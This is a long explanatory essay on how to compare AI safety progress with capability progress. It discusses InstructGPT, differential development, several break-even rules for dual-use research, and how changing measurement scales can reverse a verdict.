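# How to measure safety and capability when comparing their rates of progress

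## What a safety-to-capability ratio is meant to decide

A safety-to-capability ratio divides progress in making artificial intelligence safe by progress in making it powerful. Funders, AI companies and researchers use such ratios because much safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and they want to know whether a particular piece of work improves safety enough to justify the added capability. People who calculate these ratios have not agreed on what to count. They can use money, researchers, computing power, papers, test scores, time or estimated risk, and the choice can change the result.

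InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), is a typical case. Its developers started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of web text and often made up facts or ignored instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt. The developers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in further training.

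The new model behaved better than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests of bias. It was also a much better product. The contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

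If the team had known all this beforehand, should it have gone ahead? The drop in invented facts looks like a safety gain, but a better product also brings in money for stronger models. The 85 percent preference could count as either safety or capability, since the contractors liked a model that did what they asked and customers pay for the same thing. Early versions also did worse on several standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and largely removed by changing the training. Anyone who measured capability by those tests alone would have found a negative capability change for the early versions, and a ratio with a negative denominator couldn't be used to make the decision.

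### Why people compare rates of progress

The comparison goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Too many states act independently, surveillance is limited, and with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

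Bostrom added that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a country one trusts is making them. Judging whether vaccines and weapons have advanced equally requires a unit that covers both, and Bostrom does not give one in this passage.

AI was not on the list of things to slow down. Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers. Later writers applied the principle to AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in a guide to these terms by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, wanted work on AI safety to "outpace" work on AI capability, so that people build safe superhuman AI before any other kind. Moving faster and finishing first are separate aims, because the slower of two efforts can still finish first if it has less left to do.

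*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason why relative speed matters even if safety research keeps advancing. When developers hurry, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability. Safety researchers then have less time to study those systems before more capable ones arrive, so they can be expected to make less progress at each level. An absolute count of safety results would miss this, because it could rise every year even as researchers were less prepared for each new generation of systems than for the last.

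In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) write that society should seek "a high ratio of progress in AI safeguards, relative to progress on AI capabilities" to minimise large-scale risks. They define safeguards broadly, including both licensing rules for developers and better defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. But their recommendations narrow the denominator to "potentially dangerous" capabilities. Better translation from French, for example, would count as progress on AI capabilities in general but hardly at all as progress on potentially dangerous ones.

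Their worry is that alignment work can lower this ratio, and they describe four ways in which it might:

- It can make existing systems more useful, which brings developers revenue for the next generation and gives them better tools for AI research. Their example is GPT-4, which training on human feedback made more useful and so easier to sell.
- It can produce ideas that help capability researchers. One group that extended how much text a model can take in credited research on the inner workings of networks.
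- Researchers who mainly want to advance capability can obtain money or computing power that a funder meant for alignment.
- Talk of dangerous AI can persuade people that powerful AI is possible and worth building.

Guest and colleagues do not claim that these effects are large. Stray ideas from alignment research may add little because so many people already work on capability deliberately, and the power of AI already gets plenty of attention. They also consider the objection that a high ratio matters less today because safety work may be easier later, when researchers can examine the risky systems themselves and have advanced AI to help. Even if that is right, a high ratio would still matter at some later point.

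### What the words cover

Capability is what an AI system can do. Guest and colleagues call one system more capable than another if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so two people with different task lists can disagree about whether capability rose at all. Others use "capability" to mean commercial usefulness, and InstructGPT gained far more on that measure than on academic tests.

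Safety progress is any gain in knowledge, methods or system behaviour that lowers the chance of serious harm from AI. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with whether a system acts as its developers intend. Alignment and overall safety can move in opposite directions, so a measure of alignment is not a reliable measure of safety. For example, a developer with bad aims becomes more dangerous when its systems obey it. Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which partial alignment can make release profitable for the developer while the remaining risk is still too high for everyone else. The developer would not release a very unreliable system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too.

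A dual-use project is a research project that advances both safety and capability, as InstructGPT did. Its capability side effect, which many writers call a capabilities externality, is the capability progress it causes beyond what would have happened anyway. If other laboratories would have found the same method a few months later, the side effect is only that the capability progress came a few months earlier. The same reasoning applies to the safety benefit.

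### Amounts, speeds and stages

A stock is the amount that has built up so far, like the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the amount added over a period, like the litres per minute from the tap. Safety research has both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety work as building a stock of knowledge, all of which reduces the danger in every later month, so knowledge gained earlier protects for longer.

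The ratio of safety to capability can look very different depending on whether it compares stocks (total knowledge) or flows (knowledge gained over a period). In an invented example, safety knowledge starts the year at 10 units, capability knowledge starts at 100, and each gains 5. The ratio of flows is 1, which would suggest parity, but the ratio of stocks rises only from 0.10 to about 0.14.

Measures also differ in whether they track inputs, outputs or outcomes. A town that wants fewer deaths in house fires can track its spending on prevention (an input), the number of homes with working smoke alarms (an output) or the deaths themselves (the outcome). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies, includes a measure of each kind: a minimum share of computing power for safety research, a capability index based on tests, and a ceiling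 on risk, for instance less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group regards everything except the ceiling as an imperfect proxy for the real goal. But the ceiling depends on risk assessors' subjective estimates, whereas an auditor can check a share of computing power.

Outputs also don't necessarily change in proportion to inputs. In Gan's reference case, a company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, a safety-to-capability input ratio of 1 to 10. If it halves the capability share and uses the freed computing power to serve customers, the input ratio doubles to 1 to 5. But if the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as in one of Gan's examples, capability research slows only to about 71 percent of its former pace. With safety research continuing as before, the ratio of the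 two speeds rises by about 41 percent. A funder who assumed that relative progress had doubled along with the input ratio would greatly overestimate the change.

### Describing, judging and setting targets

People use ratios for at least three jobs, and a number that suits one of them can mislead in another.

One use of a safety-to-capability ratio is to describe what a company or the whole field is doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of what such a report might look like. In it, 4 percent goes to other research and 64 percent to capability research, a ratio of 1 to 16. A further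 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, programs that screen a model's use for abuse. Counting these as safety doubles the ratio to 1 to 8, so even a descriptive figure can depend heavily on how the categories are labeled.

Judging one project is different because it depends on how the project would change the world's total research. A project that contributes one unit of safety for every four of capability, in a field that averages one to sixteen, would raise the average. It might still leave the world worse off if one unit of safety is too little to make up for four of capability. Gooen and Shovelain derive limits for such cases in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. Whether a project should have to beat the field's average or some other threshold is a question about decision rules.

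Guest and colleagues recommend a different ratio for projects than for society. They advise governments and foundations to prefer alignment work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their main reason is that companies already have strong incentives to make systems useful, so public money adds more elsewhere. They set no fixed threshold. A funder with a large budget will use up the best opportunities and may then reasonably support work with a lower ratio. Even a good ratio does not prove that a project is good overall, because it covers only risk. Convergence Analysis points out that slowing a very slightly risky technology could reduce risk and still be a mistake if the technology would greatly improve people's lives.

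The remaining use of the ratio is to set a target, and the main risk there is overlooking what a percentage is a share of. Gan lists two well-known figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research, 70 percent to serve customers, and 5 percent for capability research. That gives five units of safety input for each unit of capability input. Spending a third of a research budget on safety and the rest on capability gives half a unit, so the 25 percent target, though a smaller percentage, is ten times as demanding by this measure.

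The AI Futures Project then assumes, for its forecasts, that the safety research has a capability side effect worth another 5 percent of computing power. Counting it cuts the ratio from 5 to 2.5.

Targets also need definitions that companies cannot easily evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This is sensible for a cap on computing power, but it would be a poor way to judge a single project, whose entire side effect on capabilities may be an idea that needs little computing power.

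### The choices in order

Some of the confusion comes from the idea of differential progress itself, which has never had a single meaning. Shovelain (2020), in *Safety regulators*, lists the ways in which people had discussed it:

- ratios of progress rates;
- ratios of remaining work;
- correlations, for example reducing the overlap between the ability to do harm and the wish to do it;
- putting safe technology into use before developing the unsafe kind;
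- an occasional niche analysis.

Progress rates and remaining work are the two that lead directly to a ratio, and the two ratios can support opposite conclusions. In another invented example, safety research has 10 units of work left and completes 2 a year, while capability research has 60 left and completes 6 a year. Capability is moving three times as fast, but safety finishes in 5 years and capability in 10. Someone who looks at the speeds will be alarmed, while someone who wants safety to finish first should be fairly content.

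So a team in the position of InstructGPT's developers has to start with a decision rule that states what would make the project worth doing. The rule determines what to measure, which is remaining work if the aim is for safety to be finished first, or probabilities if the aim is lower risk. Next, the team chooses a scale and checks whether "twice as much safety" means anything on it. It should collect data only after that, because otherwise it will tend to measure whatever is easiest to count. Once it has a result, it can repeat the calculation with another measure that fits the rule equally well and see whether the project still looks worth doing.

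## Choosing a decision rule before choosing a measure

Two people can agree that a project yields six units of safety research for every unit of capability research and still disagree about whether it should go ahead, because one compares that ratio with the ratio of safety work to capability work remaining, and the other compares it with the current ratio in the world's research. Someone who worries mainly about running out of time needs to know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the project, and how much safety progress would make up for that.

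Below, s is the amount of safety research that a project adds and c is the amount of capability research it adds, both compared with a world without the project. People who use these rules assume that research contributions add up, so that ten small ones can equal one large one.

### Remaining work

Gooen and Shovelain imagine two finishing lines. The world still lacks some amount of research, G, before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. It also lacks some amount, F, before anyone can make such a system friendly, which for them means giving it values that humans would favour. They assume that if the world crosses the capability line first, the AI will be unfriendly, and that if it crosses the safety line first, the AI will be friendly. Under this rule a project helps if

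s/c > F/G

Before the project, the rest of the world has to produce F/G units of safety research per unit of capability research to reach both lines together. Afterwards it has to produce (F − s)/(G − c), which is lower exactly when s/c is greater than F/G. A project below this break-even ratio therefore makes the job harder for everyone else, even if its safety results are real.

In their worked example, 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research remain, so a project breaks even if it adds 10 units of safety research for each unit of capability research. They compare a rat simulation with a ratio of 6, which fails this test, to a mathematics paper with 11 and technical advocacy for friendly AI with 14, which both pass. If each project adds one unit of capability research, the simulation raises the ratio that everyone else needs from 10 to about 10.02, while the paper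 lowers it to about 9.995. A simple pass-or-fail rule would not show that it takes four such papers to undo the harm from one rat simulation.

The result depends heavily on how close AGI is. If only 20 units of capability research remained, the break-even ratio would be 100. Gooen and Shovelain point out that in that case, even a paper that contributed 20 units of safety research for each unit of capability research would make matters worse.

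They leave their units undefined but call them "directly comparable". That is enough for the arithmetic, but an assessor can't check whether the rat simulation deserves a 6. At one point they count in equivalent papers instead, and write that if friendliness is ten times as hard as AGI, a safety paper that also produces 0.3 papers' worth of AGI research will probably increase the danger.

Secrecy also changes c. Only capability research that reaches the eventual builder of AGI counts, so Gooen and Shovelain suggest that safety organisations share risky results only with each other. If half of the simulation's capability research stayed secret, its ratio would rise from 6 to 12 and it would pass. But in the discussion below their paper, one of them doubts that anyone could keep a complete recipe for AGI secret for more than about 20 years.

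Passing the test doesn't mean that the world will be all right. Some critics object to the whole idea of raising the ratio on these grounds, and Gooen and Shovelain's second model supports them. It describes a venture whose job is to ensure that the first AGI is friendly, while the outside world carries on with its own research. Each year the venture has to produce more safety research than

(F/G) × (outside capability research + the venture's own capability research) − outside safety research

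If the finishing lines are the same and the outside world produces 50 units of safety research and 20 of capability research a year (invented figures), then without the venture AGI arrives in 10 years and safety research finishes in 40. For safety research to finish by the time AGI arrives, the venture must produce 150 units of it a year, plus 10 more for each unit of capability research it leaks. If it produces 200 and leaks 5, both take 8 years. If it produces 200 and leaks 10, its ratio of safety to capability research is 20, twice the break-even ratio. The venture has then done a great deal of good, but the AI is still unfriendly because AGI arrives in under 7 years and safety research takes 8.

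The comments on the paper challenge its finishing lines. One commenter expected safety researchers to turn friendliness into a capability problem by finding a design that would be safe once somebody supplied good enough reinforcement learning (training by reward). Finishing the safety work would then require some capability research. The reply was that F should include both the search for such a design and any extra capabilities it requires. The formula still works under this definition, but an assessor may have to count the same result on both sides.

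Another comment calls the winner-takes-all assumption "the most controversial, and hopefully false" part of the model. If people have a long time to work with an AGI while it develops, safety research can finish after capability research and still be in time. Someone replied that an AI might take weeks, months or even years to become dangerous, which could still be too little time for a team to check its goals. Anyone who expects a long and manageable transition should put little weight on the break-even ratio of 10.

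### The world average

A different rule needs no estimate of the work that remains. Let S be all the safety research in the world and C all the capability research. The outcome is good if S > C/k, where k is the number of units of capability research that one unit of safety research can make safe. If k is 20, the world needs more than one unit of safety research for every 20 units of capability research.

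When a small project adds s and c, the change in S/C is approximately

(C × s − S × c)/C²

This is positive when s/c > S/C. So a project helps if its ratio is higher than the world's, just as any mark above a student's average raises that average. The constant k has dropped out, so we can apply the rule without knowing how hard alignment is.

If safety makes up 3 percent of the world's research, the break-even ratio is 3/97, or about 0.031. A project that is half safety and half capability has a ratio of 1, so it passes easily. In a world with 30 units of safety research and 970 of capability research, adding 5 of each raises the safety share from 3 to about 3.5 percent. The rat simulation also passes by a wide margin.

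How much good such a project does still depends on beliefs about k. People who use the rule sometimes assume log-uniform beliefs, which means that every doubling within some range is equally likely. For example, the world is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 units as between 2,000 and 4,000. This makes sense if research has diminishing returns and each step forward takes about as much work as all the earlier steps combined. Suppose the safety-to-capability ratio the world needs lies between 0.01 and 1, both invented figures. At a ratio of 0.03, the chance of a good outcome is 24 percent. Doubling the ratio raises it to 39 percent, and doubling it again raises it to 54 percent. If the actual ratio is below 0.01 or above 1, a small project makes no difference.

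The rule allows projects that beat a terrible average but still do harm, because it depends only on the ratio of safety to capability research. Doubling both kinds of research might bring AGI forward by years, yet it would count as neutral under the rule. That would be reasonable if time were useful only for producing more research in the same proportions, but governments also need time to write laws, and some safety work has to be done in sequence.

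Some critics also doubt that the race is symmetrical, since a hundred capability researchers might build a lethal system before 10,000 safety researchers found a way to prevent it. A defender of the rule can answer that k would then be very small, and that a project with an above-average ratio would still push in the right direction. This is true, but that push achieves nothing if the world needs far more safety research than it will ever produce.

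A better amendment is to give more weight to the futures in which the project could change the outcome. Perhaps in those futures humanity only just solves alignment, by turning sharply towards safety later on. Suppose the world has done 1,000 units of research, 3 percent of it on safety, and will do another 4,000, 30 percent of it on safety. The ratio of safety to capability research over the whole period is about 0.33, more than ten times today's. A project that is 20 percent safety has a ratio of 0.25, which is above today's ratio but below the whole-period ratio, the relevant one for this comparison.

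The same reasoning explains much of the difference between a break-even ratio of 10 and one of 0.031. In the earlier example, the world produces 50 units of safety research and 20 of capability research a year. A rat simulation that adds 6 units of safety and 1 of capability would bring the end of safety research forward by about 44 days and AGI forward by about 18. Although the simulation fails the remaining-work test, it narrows the gap between the two dates by about 26 days, which is far too little to close a gap of 30 years.

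A small project can tip the outcome only if the race is nearly a tie. With 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research left, a tie requires the world to produce ten times as much safety research as capability research, such as 200 units a year against 20. In that case, the simulation speeds up safety by 11 days and AGI by 18, so the world loses a race it would have tied. The two rules therefore have the same break-even ratio in close races. Someone who is fairly sure how much work remains can use F/G, and someone who is surer about the future mix of research can use that mix.

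Neither ratio is much use to someone who thinks the race is already lost and hopes for an unlikely rescue. That person should want as much time as possible, and may reject nearly any capability progress, whatever safety results come with it.

### Net effect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the idea that alignment and capability researchers pull in different directions. In a January 2023 interview, which *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* reproduces in part, he called the two "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other. The remark set off an argument about side effects. One participant replied that making AI smarter sooner does not make it safer, because what counts is how safe systems are by the time they can do serious harm. But the same person also thought that safety researchers worried too much about helping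 capability along the way, and proposed to judge their work by

s − X × t

Here t is how much earlier powerful AI arrives because of the project, and X is the exchange rate, the safety progress needed to make up for one unit of lost time. A project helps if the result is positive, so it breaks even when s/t equals X.

The argument for subtracting capability from safety, rather than taking their ratio, rests on a comparison of two projects. The first yields 1 unit of safety research and no capability research, and the second yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, where each unit takes about the same labour to discover. Most people would prefer the second, but the first has an infinite ratio of safety to capability. A ratio rule would therefore rank the first above every project that advances capability at all, however little safety research the first produced.

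Suppose that each unit of capability research takes away one unit of time. The smaller project is then worth 1 and the larger one is worth 10 − X. If X is below 9, the larger project is better. If X is between 9 and 10, it does some good, but less than the smaller one. If X is above 10, it does harm.

So a ratio can be fine for deciding whether a project helps but poor for choosing between helpful projects. A researcher who has time for only one of them should choose the one with the larger net effect. Ranking by ratio makes sense when the limit is on capability leakage, as it is for a venture that can leak only 5 units a year and wants to do as much safety research as possible within that limit.

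The other side accepted a safety-to-capability ratio as the standard for what is right, but not as a guide for daily decisions. It argued that researchers can easily persuade themselves that a profitable project is good for safety, especially under competition, so they should choose work with as little measurable effect on general capability as possible. The reply was that this rule would exclude realistic approaches to safety, including better reliability and learning from human feedback, while causing only very short delays. The disagreement depends heavily on whether a more saleable product counts as a more capable one, which the two sides also disputed.

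*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* gives some support to the worry about self-persuasion. According to the post, people who join an AI company to work on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one they can just about defend to their acquaintances. If that is right, estimates near the break-even point are especially suspect. The post compares the shortening of timelines with the improvement in the chance of success, so the exchange rate is the number of percentage points of success that would justify losing a month. It also suggests a way to judge training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The method helps a lot with the alignment that a commercial product requires and much less with keeping a superintelligence from killing everyone, so only part of the improvement in InstructGPT's behaviour belongs in s.

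A project that speeds up AI progress also takes time from people outside the project. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers proposals to make AI better at alignment research by improving its reasoning on questions where nobody can check the answer, as in philosophy. If this also speeds up AI research in general, people campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique or developing ways to verify the use of computing power all have less time. If the work brings powerful AI forward by a month and 40 teams depend on that month, they lose 40 team-months, which is more than the 24 gained by saving one alignment team two years of work.

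The post also points out an inconsistency in how some people estimate s and t. They expect quick gains in conceptual reasoning because AI companies have neglected it, but expect no side effect because the companies have already found all the easy improvements. If the same skill helps with both kinds of research, these two assumptions can hardly both be true. And if companies would have improved the skill anyway by the time it mattered, s may be close to zero. The net-effect rule is therefore the hardest of the three to apply, because it requires an estimate of each project's effect on timing as well as an exchange rate, which has to change if an assessor changes the units of safety.

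### Mapping which technologies unlock which

All three rules have the same weakness: the values of separate research projects often can't be added together. For example, a safe design might need both a tool for inspecting a model's goals and a method for correcting them. The tool alone achieves little, but adding the method then achieves a great deal. An assessor who gives each project ten units will misjudge both.

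The alternative is to map technologies as points, with lines from each one to the later technologies it helps unlock. Some of the points at the far end are safe or unsafe forms of superintelligent AI. Many players move across the map at once. Some want to discover as much as possible, some want profit, some are rushing to the nearest superintelligence of any kind, and some want only a safe one. A technology is good if getting it without effort would raise the chance that a safe form comes first. This depends on what everyone already has and what the other players are likely to do, so whether a technology is good can change from year to year.

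Greenblatt and Stastny think about the order of milestones similarly. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, quoted in *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, sets the goal of making AI able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous abilities. We could not tell from a total of capability units whether a project had done that.

A simple map for InstructGPT would draw a line from learning from human rankings to chat products, and then to revenue and larger models. Another line would lead to methods in which AI assistants help people judge answers too hard for them to judge alone. Whether the project helped depends on which of these steps other developers would soon have taken without it. The map also helps show that one safety project can matter even though hundreds of thousands of people work on AI. If only 50 papers a year deal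 with a particular kind of reliability, one more good paper is about a fiftieth of that work. If most of the other papers have no bearing on superintelligence, its share of the relevant work is larger.

People can disagree about the map as much as about any ratio. Whether a program is dangerous may depend on the available chips, how many robots work in factories, and how persuasive an AI can be. No formula combines the lines into a verdict, so two careful people may draw different maps and have no quick way to settle their disagreement. A ratio is still useful as shorthand for a conclusion someone reached by thinking through the map, provided others can see the reasoning.

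| Rule | Quantities needed | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining work | Project's safety and capability research (s, c); safety and capability research still to do (F, G) | s/c = F/G, or 10 in the worked example |
| World average | s and c; the world's total safety and capability research (S, C), preferably including future research in the worlds where the project matters | s/c = S/C, or about 0.031 if 3 percent of research is safety |
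| Net effect | s; how much sooner powerful AI arrives (t); safety progress needed to offset one unit of lost time (X) | s = X × t |
| Technology map | Which technologies unlock which; what other developers will do; the chance that safe AI comes first, with and without the project | No fixed ratio: the two chances are equal |

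## When a change of units reverses the verdict

The rat simulation in Gooen and Shovelain's example has a ratio of 6 and needs more than 10 to pass. They don't define the units, so another assessor could count the same safety research in units half as large, which would give the simulation a ratio of 12. It would still fail, because the remaining safety research would be counted as 4,000 units instead of 2,000, raising the break-even ratio to 20. But a funder whose policy requires "at least 10 to 1" would now approve the simulation, even though only the units have changed.

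An assessor can find out before collecting any data whether a verdict depends on choices like this, but doing so requires some theory about the different types of measurement scale.

### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a human sensation such as loudness. Its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the real dispute was over the word "measurement". He sorted scales into four types, according to how people can change the numbers without making them less useful:

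- On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and anyone can swap them.
- An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more, as with the hardness of minerals. People can change the numbers in any way that keeps the order.
- An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with degrees Celsius. People can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant.
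- A ratio scale has a true zero, as with length, weight or a count of eggs. People can only multiply by a positive constant, for example to turn feet into inches.

A two-year delay is twice as long as a one-year delay because periods of time form a ratio scale. Calendar dates form only an interval scale, so the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000 in any useful sense.

AI research uses all of these types of scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies model leaderboards as ordinal scales, capability scores inferred statistically from many test questions as interval scales, and training time and energy use as ratio scales. A safety-to-capability ratio often divides a measure on one type of scale by a measure on another.

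Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this classification into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if no permitted change of scale can make it go from true to false or from false to true. If yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. "Ten percent hotter" is therefore meaningless unless the speaker names a scale. Ratios of temperature differences pass the test. If the temperature rises by 19 degrees Fahrenheit one day and 20 the next, the ratio of the two rises is 0.95 in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

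The claim that one climate policy achieves a 10 percent larger temperature decrease than another is meaningful, because a decrease is a difference, and the ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Decreases of 1.1 and 1.0 degrees Celsius, for example, equal 1.98 and 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, which also differ by 10 percent. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) mistakenly gives this claim as an example of a meaningless one. A research project's contribution is also a difference, so it can have a true zero even when the total doesn't.

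Roberts and colleagues make two more points that matter for safety-to-capability ratios. When a statement involves several scales, the test requires changing each scale independently. A meaningful statement can also be false. For example, "I weigh 1,000 times what I weighed a year ago" is false but passes the test.

Scholars disagree about how much the test should rule out. *Measured Inference*, a paper on the philosophy of statistics, calls people "bureaucrats" if they would restrict which statistics people may calculate according to the type of scale. It also describes a middle position, that people may calculate whatever they like but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. Something like the middle position seems right for funding decisions. Calculating a ratio does no harm, but a grant shouldn't depend on a comparison that reverses when someone redefines a unit.

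### A new unit for one side

The world-average rule approves a project when s/c > S/C, where s and c are the project's safety and capability research and S and C are the world's. Suppose someone multiplies every safety figure by a and every capability figure by b, both positive. The rule becomes

(a × s)/(b × c) > (a × S)/(b × C)

The factor a/b appears on both sides and cancels, so the verdict stays the same. Rearranging the rule makes this easier to see:

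s/S > c/C

A project helps if it adds a larger percentage to the world's safety research than to its capability research. In the earlier example of a world with 30 units of safety and 970 of capability, a project that adds 5 of each raises safety by 17 percent and capability by 0.5 percent. An assessor could count safety in papers and capability in dollars and still apply the rule, as long as they use the same units for the project as for the world.

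The remaining-work rule, s/c > F/G, works the same way. Here F and G are the safety and capability research still to do, and the rule becomes

s/F > c/G

The rat simulation completes 0.3 percent of the remaining safety research and 0.5 percent of the remaining capability research, so it fails. The mathematics paper completes 0.55 percent of the safety research and 0.5 percent of the capability research, so it passes. Gooen and Shovelain assumed that their two units were directly comparable, but their rule doesn't need this assumption. Their remark that friendliness might be ten times as hard as AGI does need it. So does the statement that safety makes up 3 percent of the world's research, because calculating that share requires adding safety and capability research together.

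A change of units can reverse a verdict that depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a funder requires two units of safety for each unit of capability, and a project yields three safety papers but brings capability forward by two months. The ratio is 1.5 papers per month, so the funder rejects the project. If the funder measures time in quarters instead, the ratio is 4.5 papers per quarter, and it approves the same project. The threshold makes sense only if the funder has chosen an exchange rate, meaning how many safety papers make up for bringing capability forward by a month.

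The net-effect rule, s − X × t, subtracts the safety lost to delay from the safety gained, so it needs an explicit exchange rate, X, between time and safety. Suppes and Zinnes use a similar case to explain why people can't simply add height to weight: the total depends on whether height is in feet or metres, and no single correction fixes the total for everybody. Including a constant that changes with the units solves the problem. Suppose a project gains 10 units of safety and loses one month, and X is 12 units per month. The net effect is −2, so the project is harmful. If safety is counted in half-units, the gain becomes 20 and X becomes 24, so the net effect is −4, which is still harmful. Someone who doubled the gain but left X at 12 would get +8 and approve a harmful project. Converting X is easy, but it doesn't show whether 12 was a defensible figure.

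The technology map avoids the problem, because it compares two chances of the same event, and only their order matters.

### Moving the zero

Suppose the world's stock of safety knowledge is 40 and its stock of capability knowledge is 100, and a project adds 1 to safety and 2 to capability. The project's ratio of safety to capability is 0.5 and the world's is 0.4, so the project passes the world-average test. If we add 20 to every point on the safety scale, the project still adds 1, because the points before and after the gain both move by 20. But the world's stock of safety knowledge becomes 60, which raises the world's ratio to 0.6, so the project now fails the test.

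That extra 20 needn't come from a mistake. One assessor might start counting safety knowledge with the first papers about advanced AI, while another includes decades of earlier work on making ordinary software reliable. Test scores also lack a fixed starting point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put AI systems on one capability scale. The model fits the data equally well if all the scores move up or down by the same amount, so the paper sets the difficulty of one chosen test to zero.

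We can calculate how far the zero would have to move to reverse a verdict. In the example, the world's ratio reaches 0.5 when the safety stock reaches 50, so any shift of more than 10 units reverses it. If nobody could plausibly add more than 3 units, the choice of zero wouldn't change the verdict.

Moving the zero doesn't affect the remaining-work rule. If the safety finishing line is at 240 and the world has reached 40, then 200 units remain. Adding 20 to the scale puts the line at 260 and the world at 60, which still leaves 200 units. This is a good reason to prefer the remaining-work rule when the only available scores have an arbitrary zero, though someone has to specify the finishing lines. The net-effect rule is also unaffected, since it uses only a safety gain and a period of time.

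### Bending the scale

People sometimes switch to a scale that changes the relative sizes of steps, most commonly a logarithmic scale. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 100 and going from 100 to 1,000 are each one step.

Suppose a measure of safety rises from 10 to 15 while computing power, which stands in for capability, rises from 100 to 200. The ratio of safety to computing power falls from 0.10 to 0.075, so safety seems to be falling behind. But if computing power is measured by its base-10 logarithm, which rises only from 2 to about 2.3, the ratio rises from 5 to about 6.5, and safety seems to be catching up.

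The logarithmic version also depends on the unit of computing power. In units 50 times as large, computing power goes from 2 to 4 and its logarithm from about 0.30 to 0.60. The ratio then falls from about 33 to 25, which reverses the verdict again. Dividing by 50 subtracts about 1.7 from every logarithm, so an otherwise harmless change of unit shifts the zero point of the scale. The gain in the logarithm is the same in any unit, since a doubling always adds about 0.30. Anyone using logarithms should therefore compare gains rather than totals.

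Bending the scale can also reverse the verdict of the remaining-work rule. Suppose that AGI requires 10,000 units of computing power, that the world has 100, and that a new training method makes those 100 as useful as 200. The project that discovers the method also completes 5 percent of the remaining safety work. On the raw scale, the method covers 100 of the remaining 9,900 units, or 1 percent, so the project passes. On the logarithmic scale, it covers 0.30 of the remaining 2 tenfold steps, or 15 percent, so the project fails. The logarithmic scale is the better choice if each doubling takes about as much work as the one before, which depends on facts about AI research and not on the theory of scales.

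A debate about sudden jumps in language models' abilities depended on this kind of choice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues scored results from the GPT-3 family of models in two ways. The models improved abruptly on tasks with long answers when scored by accuracy, but smoothly when scored by how many pieces of text one would have to change to correct each answer. Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50 to 90 percent, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from about 3 to 59 percent.

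The smooth measure can mislead too. The survey also reports the objection that it rewards answers for resembling the right one even if the reasoning is wrong. And some jumps remain even under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice tests by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and by a standard measure of how far its probabilities were from the truth. Both scores still improved sharply once the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

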